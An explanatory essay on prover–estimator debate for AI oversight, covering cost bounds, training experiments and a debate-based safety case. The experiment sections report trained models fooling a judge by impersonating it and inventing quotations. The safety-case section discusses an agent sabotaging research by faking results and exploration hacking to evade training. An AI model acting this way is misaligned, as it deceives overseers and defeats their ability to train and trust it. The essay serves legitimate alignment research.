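Each gate of the circuit may call the prover's strategy once, so the limit on gates also limits the number of calls. For the software debate, q is 3, d is 2 and ρ is 1.5. If the question is 1,000 bits long, ε is 0.1 and all hidden constants are 1, the product is 3 × 512 × 1,000 × 4 × 11.4 × 100, or about seven billion.

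### When writing everything out costs more

The alternative is to write out all q^d leaves, as doubly-efficient debate requires. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q and the estimator's size by slightly more than ρ². An estimator that starts out larger than the number of leaves can therefore become smaller at greater depth only if ρ is less than the square root of q.

The bound in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper requires more than ρ being much smaller than q, which is how they describe the useful case. With a width q of 100 and a ρ of 20, each level multiplies the number of leaves by 100 and the estimator's size by 400.

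The square comes from the way the proof builds the estimator, where halving the allowed gap takes four times as many corrections.

The full argument has T = q^d steps, and the estimator's size grows roughly as T^(2 log ρ / log q). The table gives this exponent and the first depth at which the estimator is smaller than the argument, using the same n, ε and constants as above.

| Width q | ρ | Rule for the parent claim | 2^(3q) | Size grows as | Break-even depth | Steps in the argument |
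|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | majority, all true | 512 | T^0.74 | 101 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 7 | 1.75 | majority, all true | 2 million | T^0.58 | 45 | 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 2 | majority, all true | 1 billion | T^0.60 | 48 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 17 | 4 | majority, about two-thirds true | 2 × 10¹⁵ | T^0.98 | 1,097 | 10¹³⁵⁰ |
| 40 | 4 | majority, about two-thirds true | 10³⁶ | T^0.75 | 121 | 10¹⁹⁴ |
| 3 | 2 | majority, two true | 512 | T^1.26 | never | – |
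| 10 | 10 | all must hold | 1 billion | T² | never | – |

A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 5 × 10²² years for the 10⁴⁸ steps in the first row. Among unanimous votes, a width of 7 breaks even at the shortest argument length, which is still 10³⁸ steps.

Weaker evidence greatly increases the overhead, because a higher ρ requires a larger width q, and q appears in an exponent. If two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4 and q must exceed 16. At q = 16, 2^(3q) is already 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If only 60% are true, ρ is about 6 and q must be at least 37, which makes 2^(3q) at least about 2.6 × 10³³.

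Arguments in which every step must hold never break even. One example is the standard way of splitting a computation into halves, where q and ρ are both 2 and the estimator's size grows as the square of the number of steps.

### How much the assumptions matter

An ε of 0.1 keeps the overhead lower but gives a weak guarantee. Theorem 6.2 guarantees that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is only one half when ε is 0.1, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. To guarantee 95% correct answers, ε has to be 0.01, which raises the break-even depth for width 3 from 101 levels to 118, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶ steps.

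Setting the hidden constants to 1 also understates the overhead. The printed proof has a factor of 9 from gradient descent and a factor of about 4 from dividing the margin among the rounds. With ε back at 0.1, these factors raise the break-even depth to 114 levels. The estimator also has to work at every level of a debate, so the computation for a whole debate contains d³ instead of d². With the constants still set to 1, this change gives a break-even depth of 119 levels.

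The honest side in doubly-efficient debate needs O(T log T) time. Correcting the calculation to include the logarithm lowers the break-even depth from 101 to 83, which favours the estimator.

None of these changes brings the protocol close to being practical. Even if ρ were 1, its lowest possible value, an argument of width 2 would need 34 levels, or 17 billion steps, to break even.

### How many debates training needs

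Training also has to run enough debates to tell good answers from bad ones. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent that cannot locate a flaw can pick subclaims at random, which finds a single flaw once in q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims per split and d is the number of levels. In prover–estimator debate, the reward gap is on the order of 1/ρ^d, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that O(ρ^d) debates are enough for a useful signal. With q = 10, d = 6 and ρ = 2, the number of debates falls from a million to 64.

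The two numbers depend on different kinds of training signal. In the recursive debate, nearly every debate gives the same reward and a rare one exposes the lie, so training has to run until the rare one occurs. In prover–estimator debate, the gap is a small shift in an average reward that also varies for other reasons. The number of debates needed to detect this shift is roughly the variance of the reward divided by the square of the gap. That number is about ρ^d only if the variance is at most about 1/ρ^d.

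When both sides are honest and people agree on every step, the prover's reward is exactly 1/ρ^(d+1) every time, so the variance is zero.

The variance of the reward is also small when an honest prover faces an estimator that lies as carefully as it can. Such an estimator divides its error by ρ at each level, so its error at level k is at most 1/ρ^(d−k). The random draw at that level can change the reward by up to 1/ρ^k, and its outcome is uncertain only to the extent that the estimator's probability is wrong. The draw therefore adds a variance of at most 1/ρ^(2k) × 1/ρ^(d−k) = 1/ρ^(d+k). Summed over all levels, the variance is at most 1/((ρ − 1)ρ^d), which supports the O(ρ^d) figure.

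But the variance can be much larger if the debate ends on a leaf that neither side can predict. If the estimator gives that leaf 50% and the prover has to guess, the prover gains or loses half a point at full weight, so the variance is ¼ at any depth. In the example with six levels of ten, the gap is 1/2⁷, so it takes about 4,000 debates just to make the gap as large as one standard error. In general, the number of debates needed in this case grows as ρ^(2d) instead of ρ^d.

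A dishonest prover can steer towards such leaves without penalty, because its average reward from them is zero. The effect is similar whenever the prover bets on a leaf about which human raters honestly disagree.

The total computation for training is the number of debates times the computation each one takes. If training needs ρ^d debates and each estimate takes computation that grows as ρ^(2d), the total grows as ρ^(3d). Doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers produces a clear win or loss every time, so its total grows only as q^d. Prover–estimator debate can then use less computation in total only if ρ is below the cube root of q, or the fourth root if the variance stays constant. With a width of q = 3 and ρ = 1.5, it meets neither condition, because 1.5³ is about 3.4. At the 101-level break-even point in the table, training would also need about 6 × 10¹⁷ debates.

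### The protocols side by side

An argument with three subclaims per split and 20 levels has about 3.5 billion leaves. The table compares the two protocols on such an argument, with ρ = 1.5 and the same n, ε and constants as before. It also includes the simpler protocol by Li and colleagues.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover–estimator debate | Protocol by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
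| Honest side's computation | about 3.5 billion steps, times a logarithm | prover: 60 subclaims; estimator: up to 3 × 10¹⁹ calls per debate | 60 answers per debate, about 920,000 in total |
| Questions to people | at most 1, or O(K²) if answers vary | 1 per debate | 1 per debate |
| Debates needed | 1, if answers are fixed | about 3,300 if the variance is small, 6 million if it is not | about 15,300 to catch a lie with 99% probability |
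| What the debaters write out | all 3.5 billion entries | 60 subclaims and about 160 probabilities | 60 subclaims with their answers |

In prover–estimator debate, the estimator does almost all the computation. The amount the judge must read is rarely the obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, but their proof gives the debaters unlimited computation. For the argument in the table, doubly-efficient debate requires the fewest questions to people but the longest transcript. Li and colleagues describe its O(q^d) running time as "infeasible in most cases".

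The paper's own protocol starts saving work on much smaller arguments. With seven levels of three subclaims, the full argument has 2,187 leaves. A false answer survives each debate with probability at most 94.1%, so 77 debates catch it with 99% probability. The prover gives 21 answers in each debate, or 1,617 in total, fewer than the number of leaves. With six levels, the full argument still takes less work. This protocol only requires ρ to be below q, rather than below √q.

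This count assumes that the prover can answer any subclaim in one step, and it leaves out the opponent's work to calculate ρ. A short formula gives ρ for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule the calculation can involve a condition for each of up to 2^q combinations of subclaims, which is still far fewer than 2^(3q). People must also answer 77 questions in this protocol but only one in doubly-efficient debate, so the latter can still be the better choice, despite its longer transcript, when human time is scarce and machine time is plentiful.

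### Whether the estimator could be smaller

The figures for the estimator are upper bounds from a proof that was not optimized to make them small. A circuit of that size is enough, but a smaller one might be too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a matching lower bound when ρ is constant.

Researchers have greatly reduced similar bounds for cryptographic simulators that imitate ℓ hidden bits. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) lists an earlier simulator that needed 2^(4ℓ)/g⁴ times the computation of the tests, where g is the allowed gap, and presents one that needs 2^(5ℓ)/g² times as much as the tests. In 2018, Chen and colleagues reduced this multiplier to about 2^ℓ/g². For one hidden bit and a gap of 2⁻⁶⁰, the multiplier fell from 2²⁴⁴ to 2¹²⁵ and then to about 2¹²¹.

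A similar improvement to the estimator, from 2^(3q) to 2^q, would lower the break-even depth for width 3 from 101 levels to 85. The argument would still have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ steps, because the factor that grows with depth, 1/η², is harder to reduce.

The factor 1/g² also appears in Chen and colleagues' lower bound for simulators. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends this bound to predictors like the estimator. It notes that a simulator is the same thing as a predictor whose probabilities pass tests that don't have access to them. Tests that do have access, as the prover does, are at least as hard to pass, so the lower bound still applies.

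The result covers only predictors that treat the tests as black boxes and, when asked about one case, run the tests only on that case. The construction by Brown-Cohen and colleagues works this way. Any improved version that has the same two restrictions and must pass every such family of tests would probably also need ρ below the square root of q.

An estimator could avoid this limit by using its own knowledge. In the ten-interval example, it can assign equal odds immediately instead of making thousands of corrections. Also, the lower bound is for the hardest family of tests, and the tests a particular prover can run may be much easier to pass.

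Li and colleagues' results suggest the square comes from using an estimator rather than from the difficulty of the problems. For the 20-level argument, their black-box lower bound of 0.8ρ^d is about 2,700 queries for 90% accuracy. Their protocol handles the same stable arguments as prover–estimator debate and uses about 15,300 debates for 99% confidence.

Circuit complexity also makes it hard to prove lower bounds on how much the judge must read. Proving that a problem solvable in polynomial time requires the judge to read at least log n + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best such circuit bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n, so proving that the judge must read even a few bits more than log n would be a breakthrough in that field.

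## Whether the bounds carry over to trained models

Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 are about sets of strategies, whereas training produces one prover and one estimator by gradually adjusting their weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the sets could contain all language models of a given architecture and size. Their proofs do not depend on how a model learned to play, so the proofs cannot establish that training will produce models that play well.

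### What the theorems require of each player

The table lists the assumptions for the two-level software debate, with ρ at 1.5 and ε at 1%.

| Assumption | What the theorems require or allow | What training usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the estimator | a circuit that may call the prover up to about 700 billion times | a network about the size of the prover |
| Estimator's play | within 0.003 of its best possible average reward, against every prover strategy | a few updates after each change to the prover |
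| Prover's play | within 0.003 of its best possible average reward | small steps away from its current habits |
| Prover's knowledge | right about all 13 claims on 99.7% of questions | right about most claims |
| Stability | ρ of at most 1.5 on 99.7% of questions | arguments whose ρ nobody has measured |
| Rule for combining subclaims | fixed, and known to both sides | ordinary language, with no agreed rule |
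| Judge at the leaf | always right | a fallible person, or a model that imitates one |

The first figure is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might do well with far less computation. But Theorem 6.2 covers only equilibria in which the estimator could gain almost nothing by switching to any circuit within the size limit. Two networks of equal size can reach a point where neither can improve but a larger estimator could, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the prover's answers there.

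The estimator must respond well to every prover strategy, so each update to the prover can make the estimator's current play inadequate. Honest play works against any estimator, so the prover does not have to wait for the estimator to adapt. But the proof compares the prover's current strategy with a complete switch to honest play at every level, whereas training moves in small steps, and a small step towards honesty may not increase the prover's reward.

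Suppose the estimator is so unsure that it gives every combination of subclaims the same probability, and therefore every claim 50%. The random bit at the opening matches the prover's answer half the time whether the answer is right or wrong, so the prover earns 0.148 on average. The consistency checks add zero on average. At the leaf, a prover that knows whether one test result is correct gains 0.5. Its total is 0.648, more than twice the 0.296 that an honest estimator would allow. None of it depends on answering the original question correctly, so a weak estimator can remove the training signal the protocol is meant to provide.

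The requirement on the prover's knowledge is strict because the prover can lose a whole point or more on a question where honest play breaks down, but gains only 0.296 for a correct answer. The software debate has 13 claims: the original one, three lines of evidence and nine test results. If a model's mistakes on these claims were independent, it could meet the requirement only by getting each claim wrong at most once in 4,400 times. The permitted failure rate falls as debates get deeper. With six levels and a ρ of 2, provability and stability may each fail on at most one question in 12,800.

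These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and training might succeed without meeting them exactly. The 2023 protocol does not need an equilibrium, but a model would still have to learn the protocol's honest strategy.

### Advice for training

Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training algorithm. They recommend keeping its main features, including the prover's choice of subclaim, the consistency reward and the final human check.

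Brown-Cohen and colleagues also advise having one model propose a solution and supply evidence for it, while the other looks for flaws and assesses how plausible the evidence is. In much of the earlier experimental work, the debaters differed only in who spoke first.

They want the models to express uncertainty as explicit probabilities. A developer could ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "true". For example, both models could read the prover's argument step by step and rate each claim, and the developer could compare their probabilities. The probabilities are useful only if they match how often the claims are true.

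They also recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, but this does not make the estimator larger or give the prover knowledge it lacks.

### Guan and Hou's experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) reported what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover–estimator debate with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, which the prover then split into subclaims. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

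The prover and estimator started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but had separate weights during training. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three full debates on every question in a batch. After each iteration, the estimator trained to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth value (1 or 0). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. After every fifth iteration, the prover trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts and makes the better ones more likely. A penalty discouraged the prover from moving far from its starting policy.

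Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, with at most a mild early improvement over a run without training. Its accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat.

Guan and Hou repeated the training with Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Brier scores still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The larger model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

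In a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator could read the passage but still gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

### Whether the failure is structural

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not translate into behaviour that gradient-based training can learn. They call the failures structural rather than effects of scale or their implementation. The limitations they list make this hard to accept. They used small models and shallow debates, did not train directly on the quality of the splits, and ran no test with deliberately hidden flaws. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

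The estimator's failure is weak evidence about the incentives, because Guan and Hou trained it on labels marking subclaims as true or false rather than through the zero-sum game. Labels are a sensible substitute, since the corrections in the soundness proof also use the truth to reduce a squared distance. Learning from them should also be easier than learning from a real debate, where nobody knows the truth about most subclaims. If an estimator cannot learn even with labels, the likely causes are a model that is too small, noisy labels or incoherent subclaims.

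The prover had little opportunity to learn, so a flat KL divergence is unsurprising. It was updated every fifth iteration, which gives at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, and the penalty kept it near its starting point.

Its rewards also differed from the protocol's. They came from the oracle's feedback on the debate and encouraged the prover to find subclaims where the estimator was wrong and to reach correct final answers. Guan and Hou do not describe a consistency check between rounds, rewards that grow by a factor of ρ, or a joint estimate over all combinations of subclaims. The theorems would not apply to this game even if both players played perfectly. The paper also does not report final accuracy or results for the two planned comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary recursive debate.

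The drifting subclaims are a more serious problem because the consistency check depends on the fixed rule M_D. Stronger models would probably write more coherent subclaims, but the protocol does not separately reward coherence.

Guan and Hou propose to test the assumptions one at a time. They would first make sure the oracle gives consistent verdicts on simple claims. Next they would collect splits from a model without training it, keep the coherent ones, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities improve. They would then train both players together, leaving hidden flaws until last. This order would show whether a failure came from the game or from a model that could not perform its role.

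### Training a solver against a critic

Debate training has worked better with larger models and a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a US high-school mathematics competition. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

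Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of cases, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two peaks.

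Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the players had stopped improving. Because the win rate can stay level while both sides improve, they matched each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which neither improved consistently. The players did not appear to cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn. This suggests that training can settle down, but each version faced only opponents from nearby stages, which is a much weaker test than facing the best response among all possible opponents.

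Using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. This fits the theory's requirement that the second player adapt to the first. But Kenton and colleagues split training about equally between the two roles, so they did not test the advice to update the second player more often than the first.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. They think that debate training will by default lead to players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. An estimator cannot win this way because it supplies only probabilities, but the prover still words the subclaims and could learn to word the last one so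 that it misleads a person.

A further experiment gave the critic the true answers as training labels. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the truth. The estimator's job is closer to the first task, which modestly favours prover–estimator debate, although real debates would not come with true answers to train on.

In this game, as in the transcript protocol, one side writes a full solution and the other objects to it, but the judge rules on the final answer instead of on one disputed step. A judge who sees that a step is wrong may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

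Training the critic also had mixed results in other experiments. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that won. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. They also cite a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used QuALITY passages that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. This gave the debaters more information than the judge, which makes it easier for debate to help.

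In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that debate should be judged by whether it gets the right answer with very high reliability, rather than by whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. An improvement of two percentage points, to about 75%, does not meet that standard. These debates also did not test obfuscated arguments, because they involved one written solution and one objection, with no chain of subclaims in which to hide a flaw.

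### What critics and judges can recognise

Prover–estimator debate needs an estimator that knows roughly what the prover knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a related condition without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model both proposed an answer and critiqued it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

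| Debater and judge | Task | Change when a critic takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points, not significant |

The scale runs from 0 to 100 and weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The baseline is debates in which the proposer defended its answer alone. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis, because five pairings cannot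 establish a general rule.

Their results suggest that a model can find errors in the work of a copy of itself when it is capable enough for the task. They do not show how accurately it would assign probabilities to ten subclaims, or whether those probabilities would stay accurate against a prover trained to exploit them. Accurate labels for such a test can also be hard to obtain. *When does debate help a weak judge*, which reports experiments on code, logic and mathematics, found that machine-generated labels were often wrong and dropped three datasets because of poor answer quality.

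The theorems also assume that the judge at the leaf is infallible. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

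Model judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not significant at the 5% level. These judges read whole debates, and judging a small question at a leaf should be easier. But developers would probably use models instead of people to judge most training debates, and Carro and colleagues' results are a reason to check each judge before relying on it.

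### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four parts:

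1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes on only a small share of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The setting is safe enough to tolerate the remaining errors.

The second part relies on a solution to obfuscated arguments. UK AISI's version of the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess each path. This process would take far too much computation to run, but it would eventually expose a hidden flaw. Debate is useful only if it reaches nearly the same answers along a single path. If obfuscated arguments can win, the two give different answers, and the second part of the argument fails.

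Buhl and colleagues expected prover–estimator debate, then unpublished, to supply the missing proof. The corrected theorems supply part of it, for provers that have stable arguments and know the answer to every subclaim.

The theorems do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. UK AISI cites fast algorithms for leader–follower games as weak evidence that it could, but these games are small enough to list every strategy in a table, which is impossible for language models. Training might also stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a large one would. A model could cause this deliberately by avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and UK AISI describes the lack of a reliable defence against it as a major gap.

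One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward falls substantially, the estimator was not playing its best response. In the two-level software debate, the test would have to detect a change of 0.003. If the reward in a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 10,000 debates has a standard error of 0.003, as large as the change itself. The test would also miss any improvement that further training failed to find or that the estimator deliberately avoided.

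The theorems also assume stability without establishing it. UK AISI leaves the space for evidence about stability blank, and suggests that the protocol would still be safe for questions without stable arguments because it would return no answer to them. In the published protocol, however, the prover always answers "yes" or "no". An unstable argument reduces the prover's guaranteed reward, but developers see the average reward over many questions and cannot tell from it which answers to discard.

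The theorems also do not show that the full tree of arguments leads to the truth. Some truths may rest on patterns learned from many examples, with no argument that people can follow. A false claim might also succeed because a term changes meaning between subclaims, which a judge who sees only one leaf would miss. UK AISI notes that cross-examination can catch such shifts but that prover–estimator debate does not. The human judgements and the model that imitates them must also be free of large systematic errors. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

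The last two parts concern the agent's use after training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for focusing on justifying safety at deployment, whereas established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues do plan for continued training, regular resets of the agent's data centre, and repeated debates about each research paper before anyone uses it. They still conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety from the sketch.

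One difficulty is the permitted error rate. With ε at 1%, Theorem 6.2 allows wrong answers on almost 5% of questions. Under the safety case's assumption that each error could be the most harmful one available, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a run could take about 50 harmful ones. Reducing that to one harmful action would require an ε of 0.02%. In the two-level debate, provability and stability could then each fail on only about six questions in 100,000, and the bound on the estimator's size would be 2,500 times as large as with ε at 1%.
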